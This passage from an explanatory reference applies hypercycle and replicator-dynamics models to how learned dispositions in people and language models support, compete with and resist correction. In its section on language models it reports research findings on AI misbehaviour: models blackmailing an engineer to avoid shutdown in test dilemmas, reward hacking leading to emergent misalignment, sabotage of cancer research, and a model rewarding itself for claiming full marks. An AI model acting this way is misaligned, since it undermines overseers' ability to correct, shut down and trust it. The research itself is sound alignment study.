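Assembling longer copiers from fragments could make them easier to obtain. Szostak and colleagues describe a copying ribozyme that forms when four shorter pieces join. Synak and colleagues mention a similar process that starts from pieces of 20 to 30 letters and has a final yield of 0.5%. Assembly reduces the length that any one reaction has to produce, but something still has to copy the pieces accurately.

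### Has anyone built a hypercycle?

In 2016 Szostak and colleagues concluded that no experiment had yet demonstrated a hypercycle. Mizuuchi's pair of RNAs is probably the closest RNA system since then. Each RNA is a replicator with a different gene, and neither replicates much without the other. The pair also differs from an autocatalytic set because, if one RNA were lost completely, the other could not make it again.

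Mizuuchi's simulation treats the pair as a two-member hypercycle, in which the rarer partner gets more help and tends to recover.

The chemistry of the experiment does not clearly work this way. The same replicase copies both RNAs, and both draw on the same supply of C. If E is the amount of replicase and C the amount of that letter, the rates per strand are closer to a_1·E·C and a_2·E·C, where a_1 and a_2 measure how good a template each RNA is. If R_1 and R_2 are the amounts of the two RNAs, their ratio changes according to

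d ln(R_1/R_2)/dt = (a_1 − a_2)·E·C.

This equation doesn't favour the rarer partner. In a single pool, the better template would keep gaining until the other RNA's product ran short and both stopped copying. Copying requires both genes, but the droplets probably kept the two RNAs together, rather than a specific link from each RNA to the other. In that respect the system resembles the stochastic corrector more than Eigen's ring.

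The bacterial partners fit the hypercycle's equations more closely, because each strain's growth depends on what the other releases. But the strains feed each other rather than catalyse each other's copying, and Amor and colleagues warn against calling every such partnership a hypercycle. Their preprint was titled *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial hypercycles and their parasites*, and the published version replaced "hypercycles" with "mutualists".

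No one appears to have built a hypercycle in the strict sense. Experiments have produced RNAs that assemble one another, RNAs that depend on shared enzymes, and bacteria that feed one another. The RNAs that evolved for many rounds survived only when droplets repeatedly separated them from their parasites.

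## Could learned dispositions keep one another in place?

Someone who takes notes during a long calculation can check the result against them instead of redoing the whole calculation. Checking catches mistakes, which makes it worth doing again, and it gives the notes a use, which makes them worth taking again. Either habit alone might lapse after a few busy weeks, but the two together could last for years.

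The two habits form a small coalition, and the terms of the hypercycle model translate to them as follows:

| Replicators | Learned dispositions |
|---|---|
| Concentration | Strength: how likely the learner is to act on the disposition when an occasion arises |
| Copying | Reinforcement after the learner has acted on it |
| Copying errors | Drift |
| Coupling strength | How much acting on one disposition increases the reinforcement of another |

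*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) applies a similar idea to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A "cognitive pattern" is a computation inside an LLM that influences its behavior, and the pattern gains or loses influence during training.

Reward can strengthen a habit only if the learner sometimes acts on it, just as a helper in a hypercycle can copy an RNA only if some of that RNA remains. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) similarly point out in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that training by reward cannot increase a trait that none of a model's responses display, even if the trait would go with high rewards.

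The analogy between hypercycles and learned dispositions is weakest for copying errors. Reinforcement strengthens an existing disposition without producing a second one, so there are no faulty copies to crowd it out. Drift resembles mutation only in that it steadily weakens the disposition.

### A learning rule that works like selection

Some learning rules follow the equations of selection. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a version of a rule from the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. The learner has a probability of choosing each of several actions, and it receives a payoff u between 0 and 1 for the one it chooses. It then raises the probability p of that action by α·u·(1 − p), where α is the step size, and scales down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1.

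Suppose that two actions are equally likely, that they pay 0.8 and 0.4, and that α is 0.1. Choosing the first action raises its probability by 0.04, and choosing the second lowers it by 0.02. Each happens half the time, so the first action gains 0.01 per round on average. In general, the average change is

Δp_i = α·p_i·(u_i − ū),

where ū is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation, which also describes competing molecules, with payoff in place of copying rate.

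The match holds only under certain conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the theorem for a fixed, finite stretch of time, with the step size shrinking towards zero and the number of steps growing to compensate. Under other conditions, Börgers and Sarin find that the outcome also depends on a second effect, "probability matching", which usually means choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right.

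The long run can look very different because every payoff under this rule is positive. Even a poor action becomes more likely each time the learner tries it, and a run of bad luck can make it dominant. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, notes that such a learner may fail to settle on the best action even when it has almost done so. If the steps become smaller with experience, a practised learner that starts close enough to the best action will almost certainly settle on it. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) adds that, under the original rule, probabilities stop changing once they reach 0 or 1, so an action whose probability reaches 0 does not return.

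Neural networks usually learn by a different rule, gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time in the direction that most improves its score. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) calls the replicator equation an idealisation of this process. For a single choice between acting and not acting, the strength s of the disposition to act grows at a rate proportional to s(1 − s) under the replicator equation, but to s²(1 − s)² under gradient descent. When s is 0.01, growth under gradient descent is about a hundred times slower, so rare dispositions are much harder to build up.

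### Two dispositions that support each other

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real learner. Two dispositions have strengths s_1 and s_2 between 0 and 1, and each changes according to

ds_i/dt = s_i[(r + κs_j)(1 − s_i) − δ].

Here r is the reinforcement a disposition gets by itself, κ is the coupling strength, s_j is the strength of the other disposition, and δ is the rate of drift. The factor 1 − s_i slows growth as a disposition approaches full strength.

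The first part of the equation follows from Börgers and Sarin's rule if the learner chooses separately whether to act on each disposition, acting has a payoff of r + κs_j, and not acting has a payoff of zero. Their rule requires payoffs below 1, which can be achieved by dividing every rate in the model by the same constant. This only slows the dynamics. The drift term is not part of their rule and was added for this model.

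A lone disposition grows from a low level only if its own reinforcement, r, is stronger than drift, δ. With r = 0.5, δ = 1 and κ = 4, drift is twice as strong as a disposition's own reinforcement, so each disposition fades away when alone.

If both dispositions are equally strong, they stop changing where

κs² − (κ − r)s + (δ − r) = 0.

The two solutions are strengths of about 0.70 and 0.18. When both strengths are 0.10, reinforcement is (0.5 + 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.81, which is less than the drift of 1, so both shrink. At 0.40, it is 2.1 × 0.6 = 1.26, so both grow. At 0.80, it is 3.7 × 0.2 = 0.74, so both shrink towards 0.70. The pair therefore settles at 0.70 if it starts above 0.18, which is its critical mass, as in the chemical model. The person in the example would have to take notes and check work on roughly one occasion in five before the two habits could sustain each other.

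### What it takes to correct a pair

Suppose that a trainer tries to remove both dispositions by increasing drift, for instance by penalising them whenever they appear:

| Drift δ | Stable strength of each | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | none needed |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| above 1.27 | none | none |

At first the correction seems to have only a modest effect. Both dispositions are still at half strength when drift reaches 1.25, and if the trainer stops there and drift returns to 1, they recover completely. The collapse comes when drift exceeds

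(κ + r)²/(4κ),

or about 1.27. Both dispositions then disappear, from strengths of about 0.44.

Lowering drift to 1 again does not bring the dispositions back. They regrow from near zero only if drift falls below r, which is 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1.27, the outcome depends on the past, so the same learner under the same training can have both dispositions or neither. A short, strong correction could therefore remove an unwanted pair permanently where a long, mild one has no lasting effect. A short spell of bad training could also damage a wanted pair in a way that returning to the old training would not repair.

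If the trainer raises drift for disposition 1 alone, both dispositions persist until that drift reaches about 1.56, more than three times what disposition 1 could withstand by itself. Beyond that point both disappear, even though the trainer was trying to remove only disposition 1.

A single sudden cut to one disposition makes the pair collapse only if the cut is nearly complete. In numerical solutions of the equations, it must take the disposition from 0.70 to below about 0.02. If the disposition falls only to 0.05, its partner drops to about 0.38 for lack of support, and then both recover. A smaller cut is enough if it is held for a while, because disposition 2 cannot sustain itself while disposition 1 stays below (δ − r)/κ, or 0.125. Holding disposition 1 at 0.10 for 1.7 units of time is enough to bring down both, where one unit is the time in which drift alone would cut a disposition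 to 37% of its strength. Cutting both to 0.17 at once would also make the pair collapse.

Mutual support is still weak protection compared with direct reinforcement. With full support, either member would be reinforced at a rate of r + κ, or 4.5. A lone disposition that always got that rate would survive any drift below 4.5, but the pair fails when drift reaches 1.27. Drift harms each disposition both directly and by weakening its helper, as copying errors do in a hypercycle.

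All this applies equally to good and bad habits. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that beneficial traits trained into a language model persisted under adversarial pressure. Mutual support could produce such persistence, but so could strong direct reinforcement.

The model also does not require a learner that knows it is being trained or tries to protect its goals. In *Genes did misalignment first*, Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, writes that an AI might deliberately manipulate its training to preserve a goal, or some circuits (parts of the network that work together) might resist change without any intention, much as a selfish gene spreads. Elmore suggests that a circuit could become hard to change because disturbing it would make the network perform worse. Each member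 of a supporting pair is hard to change for this reason as long as its partner is strong.

### Is it really mutual support?

A disposition that supports itself follows the same equation, with its own strength in place of its partner's:

ds/dt = s[(r + κs)(1 − s) − δ].

The equilibria are the same, 0.70 and 0.18, and so is the collapse at 1.27. Two dispositions appearing together, resisting correction and then vanishing suddenly is therefore not evidence that they support each other. Testing for that support requires weakening one disposition and seeing whether the other weakens too, and even that result is ambiguous if the correction acts on both directly.

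A critical mass is also poor evidence that dispositions support one another, because a lone disposition can have one. Under ordinary gradient training, a weak disposition of strength s grows in proportion to s², while drift may remove it in proportion to s. If it does, drift outpaces growth when s is small, and the disposition must start above some threshold to grow. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a related result for a learner that mixes several fixed ways of behaving. If two of these earn equally high rewards, the one that starts out more common steadily increases its lead. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" pattern in reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward.

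The critical mass disappears if dispositions can recreate one another from nothing. Someone who checks work regularly might start taking notes without ever having done so, simply because checking is tedious without them. The equation becomes

ds_i/dt = (r·s_i + κs_j)(1 − s_i) − δs_i,

in which support no longer depends on the disposition's own strength. This is the autocatalytic set rather than the hypercycle. With the same numbers, the pair grows from any starting level above zero and settles at 0.78. If training erases one member completely, the other brings it back. As drift increases, the pair declines smoothly and does not disappear until drift reaches 4.5.

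If each disposition regains even about 0.02 of strength per unit of time for unrelated reasons, the collapsed state in the original model is no longer stable at a drift of 1, and the pair recovers on its own. A person who occasionally takes notes on a whim, or an AI system that sometimes sees examples of the old behaviour, might regain that much. The prediction that the pair will not recover is therefore the model's most fragile, because it assumes that lost dispositions do not return spontaneously.

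### When dispositions compete

A parasite here is a disposition that is reinforced when the learner acts on another disposition, but contributes nothing in return. Soubki and colleagues describe how this can happen through what they call trait hitchhiking. Training by reward makes whole responses more or less likely, so any trait common in rewarded responses spreads with them, even if the reward has nothing to do with that trait.

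The effect of one training step follows from the Price equation of evolutionary biology. If the measure of a trait stays fixed, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is a response's score for the trait and ω is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. Suppose that half of all responses have a trait, and one step multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the rest by 0.9. The trait then rises from 50% to 55%. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) cautions that the Price equation is only a form of accounting. It divides up a change that has occurred, but does not say what the factors will be in the next step.

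In the two-disposition model, a hitchhiker does not weaken the original pair. If a third disposition gets support from disposition 1 with a coupling strength of 4.8, it settles at about 0.74, and the pair stays at 0.70. For example, someone who hums while checking work may come to hum more without checking any less.

Parasites do harm only when dispositions compete for something limited, such as time or the same occasions for action. Replacing 1 − s_i in the equation with 1 minus the total strength of all the dispositions adds a shared limit. The pair then needs a coupling strength of at least 5.83 to survive, twice the 2.91 it needs without competition. At a coupling strength of 8, each member settles at about 0.35. If disposition 1 also supports a hitchhiker at a strength of 9.6, the hitchhiker now steadily displaces disposition 2. Disposition 1 then loses its support and fades, followed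 by the hitchhiker, just as a parasite destroys a chemical ring.

Both situations probably occur in real learners. A student can both take notes and check work, but may have to choose if only one hour is free. Competition is stronger in language models when several strategies could solve the same problem, because choosing one rules out the others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives replicator-like equations for this case and finds that training can discourage a correct strategy merely because it is less general than its rivals.

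A heuristic in Eurisko, an AI program from the early 1980s, came close to being a parasite. The program rated its own heuristics and gave credit to those that had discovered other useful ones. In a comment under Elmore's essay, a reader recalls that one heuristic got a very high rating by listing itself as the discoverer of others. It received credit for work it had not done, and the ratings were a limited good because they determined which heuristics the program would use.

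### Why a ring needs a changing objective

Larger hypercycles oscillate, but rings of dispositions need not. If each disposition supports only the next and there is no shared limit, small waves around the high equilibrium grow or shrink at a rate of

−2.28 + 0.85·cos(360°/n),

where n is the number of members. This is negative for every n, so the waves always die out. Strengthening one member only ever helps the others, and nothing pushes them down in turn. Lasting oscillation would need competition as well as one-way support.

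Gradient descent on a fixed objective cannot cycle if its steps are small enough. Each step improves the objective unless the gradient is zero, so the learner never returns to a state it has left. Steps that are too large can overshoot and cause oscillation, but this oscillation doesn't come from dispositions supporting one another.

A fixed objective also makes support between dispositions reciprocal, provided each has its own adjustable strength. If strengthening one disposition makes it more worthwhile to strengthen another, the reverse is also true, because both effects come from the same term in the objective. This rules out a ring in which 1 helps 2, 2 helps 3 and 3 helps 1, with no help in the other direction. One-way effects such as hitchhiking are still possible when dispositions share parts of a network, so that training cannot adjust one without the other.

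The supporting pair, by contrast, fits a fixed objective. Its equation is equivalent to climbing the function

V = r(s_1 + s_2) + κs_1s_2 + δ[ln(1 − s_1) + ln(1 − s_2)]

at a speed that depends on the current strengths. The middle term is a bonus for having both dispositions at once, and the last is a penalty from drift. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* notes that replicator equations in general can be written as a climb of this kind if a single function determines all the growth rates.

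When drift is between about 1.12 and 1.27, V would be higher if both dispositions were gone. But weakening either one slightly lowers V, so gradual training leaves the pair in place. On this account, mutual support in a network trained on a fixed objective is an example of a familiar problem in machine learning, the local optimum.

A real ring would need an objective that changes as the learner does, as can happen when several learners adapt to one another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that the theory of limit cycles and chaos applies directly to training several agents together, where each agent's rewards depend on what the others do.

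A single learner could also set its own objective. Learning from its own actions is not enough to change the objective, because if the rewards are fixed, the average reward is still a fixed function of what the learner does. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. The 60 runs started from the same model, but all ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed to have human-like feelings, and one rewarded itself for declaring that its draft deserved full marks. The experiment shows that a self-chosen objective can change a lot, but it did not test whether dispositions reinforced one another in a ring. The final personas could equally well come from dispositions that each reinforced themselves.

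### Situations as space, whole models as compartments

Replicators on a surface can survive in one place while losing in another. For a learner, the closest equivalent to the surface is the range of situations that trigger different dispositions. If someone corrects a pair of habits only at work, the habits might survive at home and could later spread back to work.

Suppose that, in the two-disposition model, the pair has collapsed at work but stays at 0.70 at home, and drift at work has returned to 1. The pair regrows at work if only about 3% of the difference in strength between the two settings carries over per unit of time.

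The comparison fails because situations have no fixed distances between them. A molecule affects only its neighbours, but training a network in one situation can change its behaviour in any other. In an extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered correctly when a question was labelled A and refused when the same question was labelled B, and Bob did the opposite.

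Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A only. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B had the reverse effect. Training on one label did not preserve the behaviour suited to the other, because a single choice between Alice and Bob governed both. The researchers had built the model to behave this way, so the result shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

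The same group also built a model that learned to treat questions differently according to the year attached to them. Training on questions from 2025 improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. Whether training in one situation removes a disposition in others therefore depends on how the learner divides situations up, which the trainer may not know.

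The nearest counterpart to a compartment is a whole trained model. A developer might train several versions and keep only the one that does best in tests. All the dispositions in a version then survive or disappear together, whether or not they help one another.

However, the tests measure only behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues that selection in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, favours agents that always pursue the assigned task, whatever objectives they were built with, because selection acts only on what agents do. A harmful disposition that never shows in the tests therefore doesn't reduce a model's chance of being selected.

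Copying a trained model also differs from random division in the stochastic corrector, because it produces no new mixtures for selection to act on. The copy has exactly the same dispositions as the original. New mixtures have to come from separate training runs, and developers can carry out far fewer of those than there are vesicles in a pond. Meanwhile, each version keeps changing as it learns, and nothing restores the dispositions it loses.

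Treating the model as the unit of selection also doesn't explain how its parts came to work together. *Design for an Individual*, which uses ideas from neural networks to study how separate organisms became parts of larger ones, argues that an explanation must start with selection on the existing smaller units. For dispositions, that means starting with reinforcement within a single learner.

### Earlier applications to minds and culture

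Researchers have applied related ideas to thoughts, brains and AI systems, but they have drawn mostly on autocatalytic sets or natural selection in general, and less on hypercycles.

The psychologist Liane Gabora applied the autocatalytic set to memory. In *Ideas are Not Replicators but Minds Are* (2004), she argues that a single idea doesn't replicate, because it has no code to copy it from. But recalling one memory can bring up others, much as one molecule catalyses the production of another, and these links can join memories, ideas and concepts into a connected worldview. In her account, the unit that evolves is this worldview. It passes from person to person in pieces and with low accuracy, and includes what people have learned during their lives.

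Gabora's *Weaving, Bending, Patching, Mending the Fabric of Reality* (2013) describes a threshold past which a mind's memories form a connected network. As the mind forms more abstract concepts, the number of paths from one memory to another grows much faster than the number of memories. A child who has absorbed enough of a parent's abstractions to pass the threshold can then acquire a version of the whole worldview fairly suddenly.

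That threshold concerns how densely the ideas are linked, whereas a hypercycle's critical mass concerns how strong its existing members are. In Gabora's network, related ideas can help a person reconstruct a forgotten one, so losing any one idea matters less. If that is right, an error threshold for single ideas also matters less, because the other ideas can correct a poor copy.

In *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008), Chrisantha Fernando, Eörs Szathmáry and a colleague explored a more literal proposal, that the brain contains units that replicate, vary and pass on their differences. They studied how patterns of connections between neurons might be copied. In earlier theories, such as Gerald Edelman's neural Darwinism, groups of neurons compete for stimulation and reward, and the successful groups become stronger but do not copy themselves.

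How much of the hypercycle's theory could apply to the brain depends on this difference. If brains copy patterns, copying errors matter, and an error threshold follows much as it does for RNA. If brains only strengthen existing patterns, the equations for growth may look the same, but there is no error tail, and new variants have to come from a source other than copying errors. For this reason, a 2021 modelling study, *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, places neural Darwinism halfway between ordinary learning and full evolution. It describes two kinds of proposed neural replicator. One copies a sequence of simple states, like the letters of RNA, and the other copies a complex state, such as a memory, as a whole.

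The main difficulty is a lack of evidence. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* acknowledged in 2015 that no experiment had confirmed the neuronal replicator hypothesis. The paper found in simulations that learning and evolution work well together, but left open how one network could copy another's structure.

The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* suggests how coalitions could form in AI systems. Natural selection can reliably favour a fitness advantage only if it is larger than about 1/N, where N is the effective size of the population. In a population of 1,000, an advantage below 0.1% is lost in noise. Parts of a network whose separate effects are too small to be selected for might persist by becoming attached to a central part with a large effect. Selection then improves the whole arrangement, which makes it harder to undo.

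The post also considers how cooperating replicators could become a single unit. They would have to exclude outsiders, act against members that stop cooperating, and suppress competition among themselves. The two-disposition model has none of these defences, so a hitchhiker can destroy the pair once they compete. The author hopes to apply the theory to circuits in Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Elmore's comparison with genes suggests that such coalitions might last longer in a neural network than in a genome. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so a gene may not have the same partners in the next generation, and selfish alliances tend to break up. Elmore sees no direct counterpart in gradient descent. The commenter who mentions Eurisko questions this, because dropout, a common technique, switches off random parts of a network during training. That could disrupt a coalition of circuits, or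 it could favour coalitions with redundant parts.

CarolusRenniusVitellius, who wrote *Fruit of Preterition*, has since become more doubtful about the whole approach. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026) argues that treating circuits as units of selection assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as a circuit. The theory makes very different predictions depending on the answer, and the obvious answers do not seem consistent.

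The same doubt applies to learned dispositions. A chemist can count RNA strands because each has two ends, but nobody has an equally clear way to tell where one disposition stops and the next begins. If note-taking and checking are two aspects of one habit of being careful, the equation for self-support describes them just as well, and there is no coalition to explain.

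## Is there evidence that learned dispositions support one another?

Two dispositions support each other if weakening either one makes the other fade faster under the same further training. To test this, an experimenter could train many copies of a learner to have dispositions A and B, weaken A in half of them, give all the copies the same further training, and compare how quickly B fades. The experimenter would then have to repeat the comparison with A and B swapped, because B would also fade faster if it were only a hitchhiker, which depends on its host, A, without supporting it.

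Traits that merely appear or disappear together do not pass this test. A student who starts sleeping badly may stop taking notes and checking work, though neither habit was sustaining the other. In a neural network, the common cause could be one internal feature that affects many kinds of behaviour. Or training may reward each trait separately, in which case each would last just as long without the other.

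No one appears to have run the complete test on a brain or an AI model. The closest evidence comes from research on how memories survive the loss of the connections that store them and from experiments in which training a language model on one thing changes many others.

### Memories that outlast their connections

Memories are probably stored in synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. But the brain keeps removing synapses and making new ones, so a memory must somehow outlast the synapses that stored it.

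Fauth and van Rossum (2019), in *Self-organized reactivation maintains and reinforces memories despite synaptic turnover*, used a computer model to study how memories can outlast the synapses that store them. Each memory was a cell assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons. Neurons that fired together strengthened the connections between them, while new synapses replaced some that disappeared. During periods of rest, such as might occur in sleep, the assemblies became active again without any outside signal. Brief reactivations each day were enough to maintain them.

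This works because when a few members of an assembly happen to fire, their strong connections activate the rest. All the members are then active at about the same time, which strengthens the synapses between them, including any new ones. A new synapse to a neuron outside the assembly isn't strengthened in this way and is more likely to disappear.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose that each vacant site has a 1% chance per day of gaining a synapse, and that an unused synapse has a 10% chance per day of disappearing, which reactivation cuts to 1%. Half of the possible synapses inside the assembly will then exist at any time, compared with 9% elsewhere. A synapse in the assembly lasts 100 days on average, but the difference in density lasts as long as the reactivations continue. If they stopped, the difference would halve in about six days, and only 3% of it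 would be left after a month.

In a model of this kind, synapses support one another. Each helps to set off the reactivation that preserves the others, so removing enough of them should make the rest disappear faster. But they are parts of a single memory, so their mutual support doesn't establish that separate dispositions can do the same. A lost synapse can also form again as long as its two neurons still fire together, which makes the assembly more like an autocatalytic set than a hypercycle.

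A 2025 model, *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks*, also let connections keep changing after training. It began with two groups of neurons whose internal connections were only partly formed. Spontaneous recalls completed the connections in both groups over 4,000 seconds without any stimulation. The study also examined whether recalls could regenerate memories that the network had partly lost. If there is a level of damage beyond which a memory no longer regrows, it would correspond to a critical mass.

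Assemblies can replace their neurons as well as their synapses. In the simulations of *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics*, connections changed according to the relative timing of the neurons' signals. The assemblies kept their members when the network learned slowly, but when it learned faster, with everything else unchanged, they exchanged neurons until their membership had changed completely. An observer could still identify each assembly by following it over short intervals.

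*Flexibility of functional neuronal assemblies supports human memory* reports turnover in neuronal assemblies recorded in people. The researchers counted a neuron as leaving an assembly if it fired less and less during the assembly's activations, and used a similar rule for joining. Over sessions of about 30 minutes, measured turnover was 21%, more than in randomly shuffled data. Half an hour is too short to tell whether those neurons had left for good. Turnover alone also does not show that the remaining members preserved the memory.

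The closest animal experiments to a removal test involve the NMDA receptor, a protein at synapses that lets in calcium and so helps start the strengthening of those synapses. *Comparing Theories for the Maintenance of Late LTP and Long-Term Memory* describes experiments in which researchers reduced one component of this receptor in the forebrain several months after training. The animals' memories of taste and of frightening experiences deteriorated. One implication is that old memories need to be reactivated repeatedly, which strengthens the synapses again each time.

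That is good evidence that something has to keep renewing these memories. It is weaker evidence that synapses support one another, because the intervention affected every synapse directly, and each might have needed its own receptors without needing the other synapses. *A Model of Late Long-Term Potentiation Simulates Aspects of Memory Maintenance* (2007) shows how this could work with a model in which a stronger synapse becomes active more often, which strengthens it again. Such a synapse is like a disposition that supports itself, and losing the receptor would harm it as much as it would harm synapses that support one another.

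Other explanations don't require mutual support. Susman, Brenner and Barak (2019), in *Stable memory with unstable synapses*, explored the possibility that a memory lies in a global component of a network's connections, which can remain stable while single connections fluctuate. An average is a simpler example. If 1,000 connections each fluctuate independently by 50% around a fixed level, their average fluctuates by only about 1.6%. Deleting one connection would barely change the average and would not make the others less stable.

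*Stability through plasticity* (2025) presents a model in which drift, meaning random changes to a network's connections, protects memories. Drift moves a memory through many arrangements of connections, and the memory spends most of its time in the arrangements that further changes are least likely to disturb. It therefore becomes more stable as it drifts. The model can completely eliminate interference between old memories and new learning, but only in a simple network that stores fewer memories than it has input neurons.

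To test whether one memory supports another, an experimenter would have to suppress one assembly without affecting a linked assembly's own synapses and receptors, then see whether the linked assembly faded sooner. The receptor experiments did not attempt such selective suppression.

### Traits that change together in language models

Language models offer a better chance of testing separate dispositions, because researchers can train many copies and measure many kinds of behaviour. Training one trait often changes others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to broader bad behaviour it was not trained on, which they called emergent misalignment. The same year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that emergent misalignment can also follow from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how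 its trainers score it.

These results show that the traits are linked, but not why. The narrow behaviour might support the broader ones, or both might come from an internal feature that the training strengthened. Soubki and colleagues suggest that the broader traits may instead be hitchhikers. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to remove the narrow behaviour after training and measure how long the broader ones lasted.

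The same uncertainty applies to good traits. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

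| Examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The last result is the most interesting, because in those examples the model only advised people and never had to act. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and why.

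This could be mutual support, in which a habit of explaining ethical reasons makes good conduct more likely and good conduct reinforces the habit. But training in giving advice could equally well strengthen a single internal feature that governs both. Kutasov and colleagues' reasoning about a related method suggests the second explanation. They also trained models on documents and stories that describe Claude's character, and expected later training on some parts of the character to bring out the whole. In one experiment, training on the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

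Another of their observations is consistent with a shared cause. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Changing a name in the prompt does not change what the model has learned, so the good behaviour must depend partly on whether the prompt evokes the Claude character. If many traits depend on the same character, they will appear and disappear together even if none of them reinforces another.

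Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that something outside the trained behaviours determines which other values a model acquires with them. They first trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a statement of how a developer wants its model to behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could acquire different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents described. If the trained behaviours were linked to other values in a fixed way, both models should have acquired the same ones.

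A trait can also survive an attempt to remove it for reasons unrelated to the model's other traits. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigated traits of Google's Gemini that persisted after researchers filtered its training examples, which another AI model, the "teacher", had written. Two of these traits were confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. The traits largely came from the teacher, although Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the remaining examples carried them.

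The experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, as OpenAI describes it, comes closer to what we would expect if dispositions formed a coalition. They mixed a small amount of training in beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training, using situations from health, law, science and other fields. The model became more truthful, transparent and open to correction. It also improved on dozens of tests for problems such as deception and harmful advice. Models trained this way were more resistant to harmful fine-tuning (further training on examples of bad behaviour).

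Mutual support could explain why the traits rose together and then resisted erosion together, but so could direct reinforcement of each trait or a shared cause. The researchers say that finding the sources of this persistence will take further work. It would help to compare these models with models trained equally hard on only one of the traits. If a trait persists because the others support it, it should erode faster in the models trained on that trait alone.

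### When traits fail to spread

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who selected the methods that carried over best and also reported some that did not carry over. For example, training on dilemmas much like those in the tests lowered misbehaviour scores on those tests but did not improve the results of separate audits.

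If most good traits strongly supported one another, improving one should help the others more often than this. The failures are therefore evidence against strong links between traits in general. They are weaker evidence against links between particular traits, because the narrow training may have taught only a habit tied to one kind of test, without changing the broader trait.

There is less evidence on whether later training erodes learned dispositions. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had read documents about the constitution. The advantage from the documents lasted, and the versions that started out better ended up better. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the dispositions already favoured, so the reward alone could have kept them in place.

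### What equations of trait selection can detect

Soubki and colleagues measured how an unrewarded trait spreads, update by update. They trained a small language model to answer arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt also included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question.

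When the suggestions were correct at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were correct 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The questions had four options, so suggestions that were correct 25% of the time were no better than random guesses. The model became sycophantic only when agreeing with the user was a good way to find the right answer. Reward alone can explain this result, without a second trait that supports sycophancy.

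In another experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a model over 20 updates. The changes they calculated with the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the changes they measured. The features changed mostly in the first three to five updates, but the model's answers kept improving after that. Traits can therefore shift very early in training, before most of the model's improvement on the task.

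A correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out mutual support. The Price equation has no separate term for one trait helping another, but its covariance term can include that effect.

A small example shows where it would be. Suppose that a response has trait A with probability p_A and trait B with probability p_B, independently of each other. Let a and b equal 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let the reward be

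R = r_A·a + r_B·b + κ·a·b.

The last term is a bonus for having both traits at once. If one training step multiplies each response's probability by 1 + α(R − R̄), where R̄ is the average reward, the Price equation gives

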